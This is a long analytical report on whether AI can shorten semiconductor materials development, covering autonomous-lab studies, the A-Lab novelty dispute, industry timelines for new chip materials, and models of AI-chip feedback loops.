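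The best film after 64 trials was 150% better than one made by spin-coating, the usual method. Much of that gain came from the coating method. The final film was 50% better than the best of the 21 starting films, so that starting film must already have been about 67% better than the spin-coated one, before the AI had chosen anything. The polymer was also already known for its high performance. The study shows that software can improve the processing of a good material within a few dozen trials, but not how many trials a person would have needed.

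Researchers can make the number of possible combinations as large as they like by dividing each setting into finer steps, which makes the AI look more efficient without saving any experiments. Leaving 4,256 of 4,320 combinations untested therefore doesn't show that the robot saved 4,256 experiments. Similar figures often appear in announcements. Nanowerk (2025) reports that AutoBot, a robotic platform at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, needed to test only 1% of 5,000 combinations, and that the same search by hand would have taken up to a year. *Autonomous platform for solution processing of electronic polymers* describes an earlier Polybot project with 933,120 possible combinations.

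Small data sets can also mislead the software. Wolf, Madsen and Dimopoulos (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization of Spray Parameters for the Deposition of Ga2O3–Cu2O Heterojunctions*, started with 12 samples and raised their device's voltage from 288 to 804 millivolts in four rounds. But the surrogate model's predictions got worse along the way, and the team had to work out which samples were reliable enough to keep.

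Identical settings do not always produce identical films, which is part of the difficulty. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, random measurement errors sharply increased the number of experiments needed when only a narrow range of settings gave good results, as is often the case with chip films. *A self-driving physical vapor deposition system making sample-specific decisions on the fly* (2025) describes how a University of Chicago group reduced the problem by depositing a very thin calibration layer before each silver film. The layer reveals hidden differences, such as traces of gas in the chamber, and the software adjusts the settings for that sample. Samsung's engineers may have less difficulty, because a production-grade tool should vary less than a university's.

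### Self-driving laboratories and the A-Lab dispute

NTT's system and Polybot are self-driving laboratories, or nearly so, and both tuned a material their researchers had chosen. The best-known attempt to make new materials this way is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which mixes powders and heats them in furnaces.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory works. The researchers supply a list of predicted crystals. For each one, a model trained on published syntheses generates up to five recipes based on similar compounds, and another model predicts a suitable temperature. Robots mix, heat and grind the powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. The scattered X-rays form a pattern of peaks that depends on the spacing of the atoms, and software compares this pattern with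 the one expected from the target. If the target makes up half of the product or less, an active-learning program looks for starting powders that avoid the reactions that went wrong.

The original article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined these products and two more that the Berkeley team had made with human help, and concluded that none were new. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and often overlooked mixtures of known compounds that fitted the patterns as well or better. The predictions were for ordered crystals, but about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions that were already known.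 It can be hard to tell the two apart with X-rays, because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them almost equally.

The Berkeley team replied in January 2026 with *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), writing that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and declaring four inconclusive. Referees reviewed this analysis. The result is now 36 of 57, and the original paper's title no longer contains the word "novel".

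In the correction, the A-Lab team concedes the point about novelty but not the claim that most products were misidentified. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The amended article counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues would call many of these products known compounds. Their criticism of the automated analysis has had some effect on practice. *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a newer A-Lab data set with 1,351 X-ray scans, combines automated fits with checks and quality scores by human experts. But the review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (2026) still gives the old figure of 41 new compounds.

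Even the corrected result is a strong demonstration of automation. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made most of its targets although its training data included no recipes for them. Active learning produced only six of the 36 compounds, and recipes based on the literature produced the other 30.

According to the article, when several sets of starting powders react to form the same intermediate compounds, the A-Lab needs to follow up only one set, which can shrink the list of possible recipes by up to 80%. That figure is the best case, and it counts recipes the software ruled out. No chemists attempted the same 57 targets by conventional means, so the study does not show how much faster the A-Lab is.

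It also gives little information about how many predicted crystals are both new and possible to make. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) reports attempts to make 34 compounds from three databases. All were stable or nearly stable according to calculations, and could suitably be attempted by melting their ingredients together in an electric arc. Three new compounds formed the predicted ordered structure, and a fourth had a known composition but a new structure. A success rate of about one in ten is a problem for any plan to save experiments by starting from a longer list of predictions.

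### From tuning a process to finding a material

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on searching for materials with a useful property. The team used a successor to the A-Lab to look for solid lithium-ion conductors, which could be used in batteries. These materials react with moisture, so the robots work in a sealed box filled with nitrogen. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the compositions. One looked for odd results and proposed explanations to test, while another looked for patterns and extended them to untried combinations of metals. Bayesian optimisation supplied suggestions in the later stages.

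The laboratory made 352 samples. A sample counted as a success if it conducted reasonably well and consisted mostly of the intended crystal structure. Of the samples that the agents proposed, one of the first 75 succeeded (1.33%), compared with four of the last 75 (5.33%). At four times the success rate, each success takes 75% fewer experiments, which is close to Samsung's target.

However, those percentages represent one success among the 75 earlier samples and four among the 75 later ones, so 71 of the later samples still failed. If the agents had learned nothing and the five successes had fallen at random among the 150 samples, the later group would still have come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. The comparison also covers only the agents' early and late choices, so it does not show how chemists would have done.

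Using fewer samples would not necessarily have saved much time either. Preparing a sample takes about 40 minutes and processing it afterwards takes 37, but heating takes 21 hours. The two furnaces hold six samples each, so 352 samples would need about 26 days of heating if both were always full. An agent that proposed one sample at a time, to learn as much as possible from each, would need the same 26 days for about 30 samples. Large batches are therefore faster per sample, as they are on a chipmaker's production line.

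AI will probably save fewer experiments in a search for materials than in tuning a process. Raising the temperature by 10°C usually changes a film slightly, so a surrogate model can learn from neighbouring results. Replacing one metal with another can change the crystal structure, the precursor and the suitable temperature at once. Data from the old material are then much less useful for predicting the new one's behaviour, and the laboratory may have to start again with a set of widely varied films.

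Tuning studies also start with a material that works. The acceleration factor is based on the number of experiments needed to reach a target, so it has no meaning for a material that can never reach it. A search for a new material includes many such materials. Suppose a team has 10 candidates, of which only one can become a usable film. The team gives up on each bad candidate after 20 films and needs 50 films to find a good recipe for the usable one, for a total of 230. If Bayesian optimisation cuts the 50 to 10, the acceleration factor for tuning is 5, the same as Samsung's target. But the team still grows 180 films of the bad candidates, so the total falls only to 190, a saving of 17%.

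To cut the total by 80%, the team would have to give up on each bad candidate after four films. Most of these studies needed more films than that to start their surrogate model, and after only four, the usable material might well look as bad as the other nine.

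## Industry records: how long new materials have taken, with and without AI

The histories of materials that reached factories show roughly how many years may separate a film that performs well in a laboratory from a product. Most of those projects began before AI could help much, so they are weak evidence about today's tools. They are more useful for working out what Samsung's five years can include and which stages took longest.

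### From research to production

The hafnium-based insulators that replaced silicon dioxide in transistor gates have the best-documented history. In Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors*, Michael Mayberry, who took part in the early work, dates Intel's internal research on high-k materials from around 1996 to about 2003. In Semiconductor Digest, Ivo Raaijmakers, technology chief of the equipment maker ASM International, says serious research started in 1997. Intel announced in November 2003 that it was moving the new transistor from research into development. In October 2007, *The High-k Solution*, by four Intel engineers (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), reported that two factories were preparing to start production before the end of the year. The project therefore took about 11 years, seven in research and four in development.

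Choosing the insulator, a step Semiconductor Digest calls "relatively simple", took up little of that time. The gate on top of it was the harder problem. Gates were then made of silicon, which did not work well with the new insulator. Intel needed metals that had the right work function and could survive a later heating step. The work function is the energy needed to pull an electron out of a metal, and it helps set the voltage at which the transistor switches. The engineers' account in IEEE Spectrum (2007) describes the search for these metals as "very difficult and full of dead ends". Intel got around the heat problem by changing the order of manufacture, adding the metal gate after the hottest steps.

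This history gives mixed support to Samsung's plan. DFT can estimate a metal's work function, so a modern screening program might have ruled out some of the metals that failed. But Intel solved the problem with a new sequence of manufacturing steps, which screening materials would not have found. Raj Jammy of the industry consortium SEMATECH also says ALD was critical to the result.

Other materials are harder to date, because the answer depends on where the clock starts and stops.

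| Material | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium gate insulator | Intel begins research, about 1996 | Intel's first processors with it, late 2007 | 11 |
| The same, development only | Intel ends its research phase, November 2003 | Late 2007 | 4 |
| Copper wiring | IBM already at work on it, late 1980s | IBM ships copper chips, 1998 | About 10 or more |
| Cobalt wiring | Intel presents its process, December 2017 | Intel ships in volume, 2019 | About 2 |
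| Ruthenium wiring | Published comparison with copper, 2017 | Samsung still considering it, October 2026 | 9 so far |
| Amorphous boron nitride | Paper in *Nature*, June 2020 | Still no data from the standard moisture test, October 2026 | 6 so far |

Cobalt's development time looks short only because the table counts it from a conference talk about a nearly finished process. It leaves out the years Intel had already spent getting cobalt into the lowest wiring layers of its 10-nanometre chips. Intel later returned to copper with a cobalt lining in those layers, so even reaching volume production doesn't show that a material is the best choice.

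Counting from the first publication can instead make a project look shorter than it was, because it leaves out earlier unpublished work. Steven Hillenius of the Semiconductor Research Corporation told Physics Today that Bell Labs, IBM and Intel were all working on high-k materials "in secret" before the industry began joint research.

Molybdenum has no usable start date from which to measure its development time. The programme of SEMI's *SMC (Strategic Materials Conference) Korea 2026* (2026), held in May, includes a talk by the equipment maker Lam Research that lists molybdenum among the new materials that three-dimensional chips need. Applied Materials, a competitor, describes a machine that grows molybdenum in contacts, the plugs that join transistors to the wiring, where tungsten is approaching its limits. The machine suggests that chipmakers intend to use the metal, but neither abstract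 gives the history of its development.

### What Samsung's five years can mean

Samsung's five-year baseline is less than half the 11 years hafnium took, so it probably leaves out part of the process or describes easier projects. If the five years run from the start of a search to a working test device, the nearest comparison is Intel's seven years of research, and Samsung's two-year target would be 3.5 times as fast. That is ambitious, but AI can shorten the kind of work done at this stage.

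If the five years end at mass production, the target is much harder to believe. Samsung would have to search for a material, build devices, integrate it and qualify it in two years, which is half the time Intel needed for development alone after finishing its research on the materials.

The five-year baseline could also be an average over many small changes, such as a new precursor for a familiar film or a purer grade of an existing chemical. Five years would then be believable even if it included the time to reach production. But a target for such projects would have little to do with the problems Koo described, which are replacing copper and finding a new capacitor material.

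Replacing the gate insulator was also unusually hard. Bohr and colleagues call the result the first big redesign of the transistor since the late 1960s, and it needed a new insulator and new metals at once. A single new film that fits between existing layers should take less time. Copper's complications included the barrier layer and a new way of forming the lines, so the two best-known cases probably took longer than an ordinary material would.

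The equipment industry's estimates are close to the historical ones. Oreskovic (2026), in *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future*, reports that Applied Materials puts the typical time from concept to commercial use at 10 to 12 years for a new generation of chip architecture. A generation involves much more than one material, but a new material often can't enter commercial use until a new generation does. If Samsung's five years are part of such a period and the rest stays the same, cutting them to two would shorten the total to seven to nine years, a reduction of 25% to 30%.

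### Amorphous boron nitride since 2020

Amorphous boron nitride, a possible successor to porous low-k films, is a good test case from Samsung's own research. *New study unveils ultrathin boron nitride films for next generation electronics*, from the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST), describes the 2020 *Nature* paper on the material, a joint project of UNIST, SAIT and European partners. Lee reported in *'Smaller and Faster'... Samsung Electronics Accelerates Development of 'Future Semiconductors'* that the film had a k of 1.78, compared with about 2.5 to 2.7 for the porous insulators in use, and that the team could grow it over a large area at 400°C. Samsung expected it to be useful particularly in memory chips for servers.

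The industry's roadmap calls for such a material by 2028, according to *Ultralow-dielectric-constant amorphous boron nitride*, a conference abstract. The insulator needs to have a k of 2 or less, be strong, and keep metal atoms from escaping. In July 2020, that seemed to leave eight years to develop the new film. Park Seong-jun, who led the research at SAIT, said at the time that academia and industry had more work to do before manufacturers could use it.

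A later study, *Amorphous Boron Nitride as an Ultrathin Copper Diffusion Barrier for Advanced Interconnects* (2024), tested whether the boron nitride film can stop copper from reaching the silicon below. The team simulated the film with machine-learned force fields. They also grew films 3, 5 and 7 nanometres thick, heated them to between 400 and 600°C and looked for crystals of copper silicide, which form where copper gets through. The simulations agreed with the tests. The study removed one doubt about boron nitride and is a successful use of AI on a chip material.

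Five years after the *Nature* paper, *Atomic-Scale Origins of Oxidation Resistance in Amorphous Boron Nitride* (2025) was still examining how the material withstands oxygen. A December review, *Amorphous boron nitride* (2025), lists control of defects, the boundaries with other materials and production at scale as future challenges. The moisture data that Baek and colleagues looked for were still missing in October 2026. The lower k of the two films they compare, 2.58, is no better than that of the porous insulators of 2020, although the film may be much stiffer.

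A project that began with the *Nature* paper would have finished in June 2025 at Samsung's old pace of five years, or in June 2022 at the new pace of two. There is no public sign that Samsung finished one by either date. 황's report of Koo's talk in October 2026 does not mention boron nitride. Samsung may have dropped the material or be developing it privately, but a single talk is weak evidence for either.

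The case is still evidence against the idea that finding candidates is the bottleneck. Samsung had an excellent candidate in 2020, with a measured k and a growth temperature that chips can tolerate. It lacked a way to make a film that would keep that k, stick to adjacent layers and survive moisture in a patterned chip. Five times as many candidates would have left all of that work to do. A model that could predict these problems might have helped more, by helping Samsung find a better precursor or decide to stop early.

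### Earlier promises to halve the time

The US government set a similar target in June 2011, when President Obama launched the Materials Genome Initiative. The programme aimed to bring new materials to market at least twice as fast and at a fraction of the cost, using shared databases, better simulation and closer links between calculation and experiment. According to its founding document, new materials usually took 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use.

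Success is hard to judge against a baseline of 10 to 20 years. Half of that is 5 to 10 years, so a project that took 10 years could count as a success or as no change at all. A 2018 economic analysis that RTI International prepared for NIST estimated what better shared data and models could be worth to manufacturers, but it did not measure any time the initiative had already saved them.

The initiative did leave useful tools. One of the best known is the Materials Project, on which several of the computer studies above depend. But databases help mostly at the start of development, and they can save time there without noticeably shortening the whole process. Fifteen years after the launch, Applied Materials still gives 10 to 12 years as typical for chips. Comparing this with the 2011 figure is crude, since that figure covers all industries, but there is no sign that development time has halved.

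Applied Materials expects its EPIC Center to cut the time from concept to commercial use to as little as six years, Oreskovic reports. The company opened the research building in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2026 and expects to spend $5 billion on it over time. Samsung is one of five founding partners, with TSMC, Intel, SK hynix and Micron.

Applied Materials' figures have changed over time. In 2023, Electronic Design reported the company's estimate of a traditional cycle as 10 to 15 years, with a saving of up to 30%, which would leave 7 to 10.5 years. In February 2026, Asia Electronics Industry's *Samsung Joins Applied’s EPIC Center, to Soar Chip R&D* still gave 10 to 15 years. By October the baseline was 10 to 12 years and the best-case saving had grown to between 40% and 50%. The centre had only just opened, so finished projects cannot explain the change. Applied Materials also sells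 equipment to the companies it wants as partners, which gives it a reason to describe the traditional cycle as slow.

The promised time saving comes mainly from doing the stages of development together and in parallel, rather than from AI. Materials research, equipment development, and integration and pilot production traditionally take place in separate locations, with a handover after each, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials opens $5 billion EPIC Center in Silicon Valley* (2026). At EPIC, engineers from the chipmakers and Applied Materials will do this work side by side and in parallel. Applied Materials' *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center* attributes delays of "years at a time" to the handovers.

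Suppose a film takes two years of materials research, then two of equipment development, then two of integration, for a total of six years. If each stage starts when the previous one is half finished, the second starts after one year and the third after two, and the project ends after four. This saves two years with the same number of experiments and no better predictions. But engineers sometimes design equipment for a film that later fails, so overlapping the stages wastes more work unless the early choices are good. Better prediction and parallel development could therefore reinforce each other.

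The effect of AI will be hard to isolate at Samsung, because a material it develops between 2026 and 2028 may also benefit from EPIC and from the extra patterned wafers for suppliers that 권 reported in July. Song Jai-hyuk, the chip division's technology chief, said that EPIC would help the two companies speed up everything from developing a technology to using it (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 美 반도체 R&D센터 공개…삼성·SK 참여*). If the material is ready in two years, Samsung could credit AI with time saved mostly by EPIC and the extra wafers.

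### What companies say about AI

The SEMI conference in May 2026 was titled *AI Enabled Materials Breakthroughs*. Only two of the six abstracts in its programme, those from Merck and LG AI Research, describe using AI to develop materials. Most of the others mention AI only as a source of demand for chips, or not at all. Samsung's abstract, on cleaning wafers, does not mention AI.

Merck, a German supplier of chip materials, describes the more relevant method. Its subsidiary Intermolecular makes films from several elements at once by physical vapour deposition, in which atoms travel from solid sources to the wafer. A spot nearer one source gets more of that source's element, so a single wafer can carry a range of compositions. Intermolecular then uses small electrical test cells to measure how each composition performs. Machine learning supports every stage from making precursors to combining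 the film with other materials.

Merck claims in its abstract that the combination "significantly reduces" the time between discovering a material and using it in a device, but gives no figure or baseline. Much of the saving may come from putting many compositions on one wafer, which would work without AI. The method also suits flat test cells better than finished chips, because atoms that travel in straight lines coat the top of a deep, narrow hole more thickly than the bottom. A composition found this way may therefore need a precursor and an ALD recipe before it can go into a DRAM capacitor.

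LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the South Korean LG group, presented a system called EXAONE Discovery. Its agents collect data from the literature, propose molecules, predict their properties and work out how to make them. LG designed it to connect to automated laboratories, so that results can improve the next proposals. In the abstract, LG promises to show higher research productivity in several industrial uses, but again gives no number. Property prediction, molecule design and synthesis planning all belong to the early stages of a chip project.

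Both companies have an interest in these claims, since Merck wants chipmakers to buy its materials and services and LG is promoting its own software. The claims may still be true. Suppliers may have good internal figures that they will not show to competitors, and a conference abstract has little room for evidence. But without a baseline, an outsider cannot tell whether the saving is 10% or 90%.

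Samsung's simulation of heat and deformation is an exception, since 박 gives both the old time and the new one. Companies can more easily publish large speedups for small tasks like this, because a calculation takes a day and anyone can time it with each method. Materials projects are harder to compare because they take years, no company runs the same one twice, and the people who remember how long the last one took may have moved on.

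### The study that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics PhD student at MIT, appeared in November 2024. For about six months, it seemed to offer the missing evidence from a real firm. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*, it described an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

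The paper spread quickly, although no journal had published it. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both referred to it. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had praised the work but later came to doubt it and reported their concerns to the university.

In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) stated that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research. MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive where it had appeared and contacted the journal that was considering it. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. Student privacy law kept MIT from disclosing what the review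 had found, so the public record does not show exactly what was wrong with the data.

The 44% gain in materials and the 17% gain in products have no reliable data behind them, so they deserve no weight as evidence for or against AI's usefulness. They look plausible because one would expect a larger gain in materials than in products if AI speeds up the early stages of development and the later ones stay slow.

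MIT's statement removes what looked like the best measurement of how much AI helps materials companies, though it does not show that AI fails to help them. The statements by Merck and LG cannot replace that measurement, because neither compares similar teams with and without AI. The remaining evidence consists of laboratory studies with known methods but modest relevance to factories, and highly relevant company claims with almost no method.

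A company could fill the gap fairly cheaply by giving a new tool to a randomly chosen half of its materials teams and to the rest a year later. Comparing how many films from each group pass a fixed electrical test in that year would give an early answer. Comparing how many materials reach production would be far more convincing, but it could take most of a decade, and the tool would be long out of date by then.

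That delay also helps Samsung's case. A 10-year project that brought a material into production in 2026 began in 2016, before any of the current language models or general-purpose force fields existed. No finished long project can yet reflect the tools that researchers adopted in 2026. The historical record is therefore good evidence of which stages are slow, but not of how fast a project starting today could go.

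### Delays that prediction cannot remove

Some waiting times depend on physics or on other companies. A common stress test on finished devices runs for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Precursor suppliers also need time to build up production, and they have little reason to start before the chipmaker commits to the material. None of EPIC's ten industrial partners in Evertiq's report is primarily a precursor maker, so the wait for suppliers may remain for now.

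Customers add a further delay. Buyers of advanced memory test new chips on their own schedule before they place large orders, and a chipmaker usually introduces a major new material with a new generation of chips. If a generation arrives every 24 months, a material ready at month 50 misses the second one by two months and has to wait until month 72. If it were ready three months sooner, it could be introduced at month 48, two years earlier. Having it ready at month 30 would bring no further gain, because the next generation would still arrive at month 48.

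A shorter development time can therefore matter a great deal or not at all for any one product. The gains and losses should roughly average out over many projects, but a company that reports only its successes could pick those where saving a little time got the material into an earlier chip generation.

The usual reply is that AI can save time by reducing the number of times a team has to repeat the tests, even if each test takes as long as before. Suppose a material fails four rounds of stress tests and passes the fifth. Each round needs new wafers, which take about two and a half months to make, and then six weeks of testing, so five rounds take about 20 months and one takes about four. A model that helped the team get the material right the first time would save nearly 16 of the 36 months that Samsung wants to save.

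Lolur, Padbury and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of Computing for Materials Science Challenges* that materials searches go wrong when they look for the best predicted performance and leave manufacturing for later. Their group includes researchers from Airbus, Bosch, Toyota's research institute and several national laboratories. They describe alloys that pass laboratory tests but gather defects during machining, and battery materials that fail early because large-scale production introduces disorder. They recommend looking for a "robust optimum", a material that keeps its performance when conditions vary.

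A search that ranks materials by their highest dielectric constant (k) can choose one that often fails in production. Suppose a capacitor needs a k of at least 45, and the temperature in the growth chamber is equally likely to be anywhere within 5°C of its setting. Film A has a k of 60 at the set temperature but loses 4 for every degree of error, so it falls below 45 when the error exceeds 3.75°C, and a quarter of production fails. Film B has a k of 50 and loses 0.5 per degree, so it never drops below 47.5. The search would still rank film A first, and the team would discover the mistake after paying for patterned wafers.

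To pick film B, a model must account for how k varies with growth conditions. Ranking by calculated properties also depends on the approximation used. Lolur and colleagues note that results for the same system can differ by tenths of an electronvolt between approximations, a difference often large enough to change the order of the candidates.

Their article is expert opinion. It gives no figures for how many materials fail late or how many of those failures a model would have caught, and its examples come from outside chipmaking. The argument is still strong in Samsung's case, because a large chipmaker should have more records of late failures than any university. If recorded, Intel's failed attempts with gate metals would have been excellent training data for the next search.

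## Forecasts: what faster materials development would do for chips and AI

### Earlier materials or more of them

If Samsung met its target, a project that began in late 2026 would finish in late 2028 instead of late 2031. Materials would arrive earlier, but the company would not necessarily produce more of them per year. In a steady state, the number of materials finished each year equals the number of projects under way divided by the years each one takes. A company with ten five-year projects under way finishes two a year. If its projects took two years, it could finish five a year by keeping ten under way, but it would still finish only two a year if it kept starting two a year.

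Even then, output would rise temporarily. Projects started before late 2026 would continue at the old pace, and the last of them would finish in late 2031. The faster projects would start to finish in late 2028, so the company would complete four materials a year for three years. Anyone looking at the figures in 2030 could easily mistake this for a lasting doubling, but output would drop back to two a year after late 2031. The company would then stay six materials ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

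A shortage of factory trials could prevent even the bulge. Suppose each material needs 12 trials on patterned wafers and the production line has room for 24 a year. Then at most two materials could finish each year, however good the AI is, and a fast project could finish in 2028 only by taking wafers from an older one. Cutting the trials to six per material would raise the limit to four a year once the older projects had finished. Eight two-year projects would then be under way at once, fewer than the original ten, although each would probably need more people and machines at any one time.

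### Which chip generations could use a new material

Samsung's contract chipmaking business has published dates for its next manufacturing processes, which it names after nominal sizes in nanometres. The dates below come from Financial News' *Samsung Electronics says 1.4-nanometer process is on track for mass production* (2026), SamMobile (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*. "Ready" means ready for mass production.

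| Process | Planned production | Material ready in late 2028 | Material ready in late 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF2P Plus and SF2X (2 nm) | 2027–2028 | Too late | Too late |
| SF1.4 (1.4 nm) | 2029 | Only if Samsung plans for it in advance | Too late |
| SF1.4 Plus | 2030 | Possible as an upgrade | Too late |
| SF1A (1 nm class) | Around 2030 | Possible | Too late unless the date slips |

On these dates, a material developed on the new schedule could be ready in time for up to three of the processes in the table, while one on the old schedule would miss them all. This assumes that Samsung's two years include qualification and supply. If they end with a working test device and development then takes another four years, as it did for Intel's hafnium transistor, production would begin in late 2032, which is also too late for every process in the table.

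Samsung would have little time to add a new material to SF1.4 in any case. Customers design chips for a process well before production starts and need to know early how its transistors and wires will behave, so Samsung would have to commit to the material while it was still in development. SF1.4 Plus is a refinement of SF1.4, so a better insulator or a purer precursor is more plausible there than a new wiring metal. SF1A allows for bigger changes, but it will also be Samsung's first process to use High-NA EUV, a new type of lithography machine that prints finer patterns. Introducing a new metal at the same time would make defects harder to trace.

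Samsung planned to start 1.4-nanometre production in 2027, too early to use materials from any project that began in late 2026. According to SamMobile, it postponed the process by two years to work on the yield of its 2-nanometre chips, the share that function. The reported cause was a manufacturing problem, not a missing material. Chips can also improve considerably without new materials. Shin Jong-shin, who heads design platform development at Samsung, said the step from the first 2-nanometre process to the second brings up to 15% higher clock speeds and 26% better power efficiency. More than half of the gain comes from adjusting the chip's design and the manufacturing process to suit each other.

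These plans cover processors. A new capacitor material for DRAM would follow the schedule of Samsung's memory business instead.

### How better chips could speed up AI

Better chips let AI developers train larger models and run more of them. If those models can do research, they may help design still better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes this feedback loop from two others in which AI also improves something that leads to better AI.

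| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other software | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | The quality of each chip | Many months to change factories and make a stock of chips | About 65% | A further 10⁶-fold |
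| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build factories | About 80% | A further 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The percentages are judgements informed by data, and they apply only if AI already does all the relevant work and regulation or conflict does not interfere. For chip technology, the main evidence is that doubling all inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of the computation a dollar buys. Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller return from AI, but probably still more than one doubling, because AI would supply the thinking but not the laboratories and machines.

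If AI does the research, and its capacity doubles along with chip performance, each doubling of performance will come faster than the last only if doubling total research effort more than doubles performance. Let r be the number of times performance doubles when total research effort doubles. Each new doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but AI has twice the capacity to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. With r = 2, that factor is about 0.71, so if the first doubling took 24 months, the next three would take about 17, 12 and 8.5 months. With r = 1, every doubling would take 24 months, and with r = 0.5, each would take twice as long as the last.

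This calculation leaves out delays, which vary greatly within the chip-technology loop. A factory can start making a new design within weeks if the design suits its existing process. Making as many chips as the world already has would take about a year, judging by how fast Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has been doubling. Improvements to lithography machines take longer, because the Dutch company ASML must build the machines and chipmakers must install them.

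Basic materials science sometimes has the longest delays. Davidson and colleagues treat it as a smaller driver of progress than chip design or ASML's research, and they argue that such slow parts need not limit overall progress. In their view, AI would first speed up the faster parts, and the resulting better AI would then shorten the delays in the slow ones. Meeting Samsung's target would therefore improve one of the less important inputs. But materials may matter more than this implies. If Koo is right that shrinking alone no longer improves chips enough, future gains will depend more on new materials than past gains did.

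Samsung's target covers only one step in the feedback loop between AI and chips: using AI to develop materials faster. To complete the loop, those materials would have to improve chips enough to produce better AI, and that AI would have to speed up the next round of materials research. A company could meet the target with ordinary software without completing the loop.

### What could hold the loop back

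A Samsung engineer who builds AI models for one of the company's American factories doubts that even very capable AI would increase chip production much. In the undated post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a personal view, the engineer imagines AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that with such AI, advanced chip capacity would grow by about 17% to 18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. After three years, capacity would be only 8% to 11% higher than without the AI.

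The reasoning is that most of the delay comes from physical work. A new factory takes two to four years to build. A machine for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. Leading factories have needed one to two years of trial production to reach a good yield, because a change at one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. AI could analyse each batch faster, but the factory would still have to make it.

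The engineer calls the growth estimate "ultimately a guess", and the post gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The general point about factories has better support. *Silicon ceiling* quotes C.C. Wei, head of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years and "there are no shortcuts". TSMC's most advanced factories were already running at full capacity. But equipment output can rise with demand. *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter, reports that ASML plans to expand its capacity to make standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027.

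These limits are a stronger objection to the chip-production loop than to the chip-technology one. If the world cannot make many more chips, making each chip better becomes more valuable. The same is true if energy is limited, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists energy among the possible limits on AI feedback, along with hardware and the number of experiments laboratories can run. A chip with 26% better power efficiency can do about a quarter more computing on the same electricity, so a wiring metal with lower resistance could help most when power is scarce. The need for trial production, by contrast, slows both loops.

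More AI researchers would not remove that need. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator would let them run many of the tests at once. Trammell argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the tools for dividing it up and combining the results. A thousand AI agents waiting for the same three-month wafer trial are short of tools, so a good model of how a film behaves in a finished chip would help them more than another thousand agents.

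Some recent models nevertheless predict explosive growth with little automation outside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several research sectors make one another more productive and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, where the modelled growth becomes infinite. In the model, bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to meet in materials development, where the last tasks left to automate include wafer trials and endurance tests.

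*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) focuses on how long each cycle of improvement takes. Ord points out that many economic models treat improvement as continuous, whereas real AI systems and chips improve in steps. A singularity would then require infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the time per step has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If each step takes a fixed time, larger gains per step cannot produce a singularity.

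Ord illustrates the explosive case with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the total time approaches four years however many doublings there are. If each generation of chips takes at least a year to develop and make, the first doubling still takes two years, but every later one takes a year. Chips are then 512 times faster after ten years, which is extremely fast progress but ordinary exponential growth from the second year on. Ord thinks a minimum time per step is likely, and gives developing a successor to EUV lithography as an example of a loop that takes decades.

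### What three years would change

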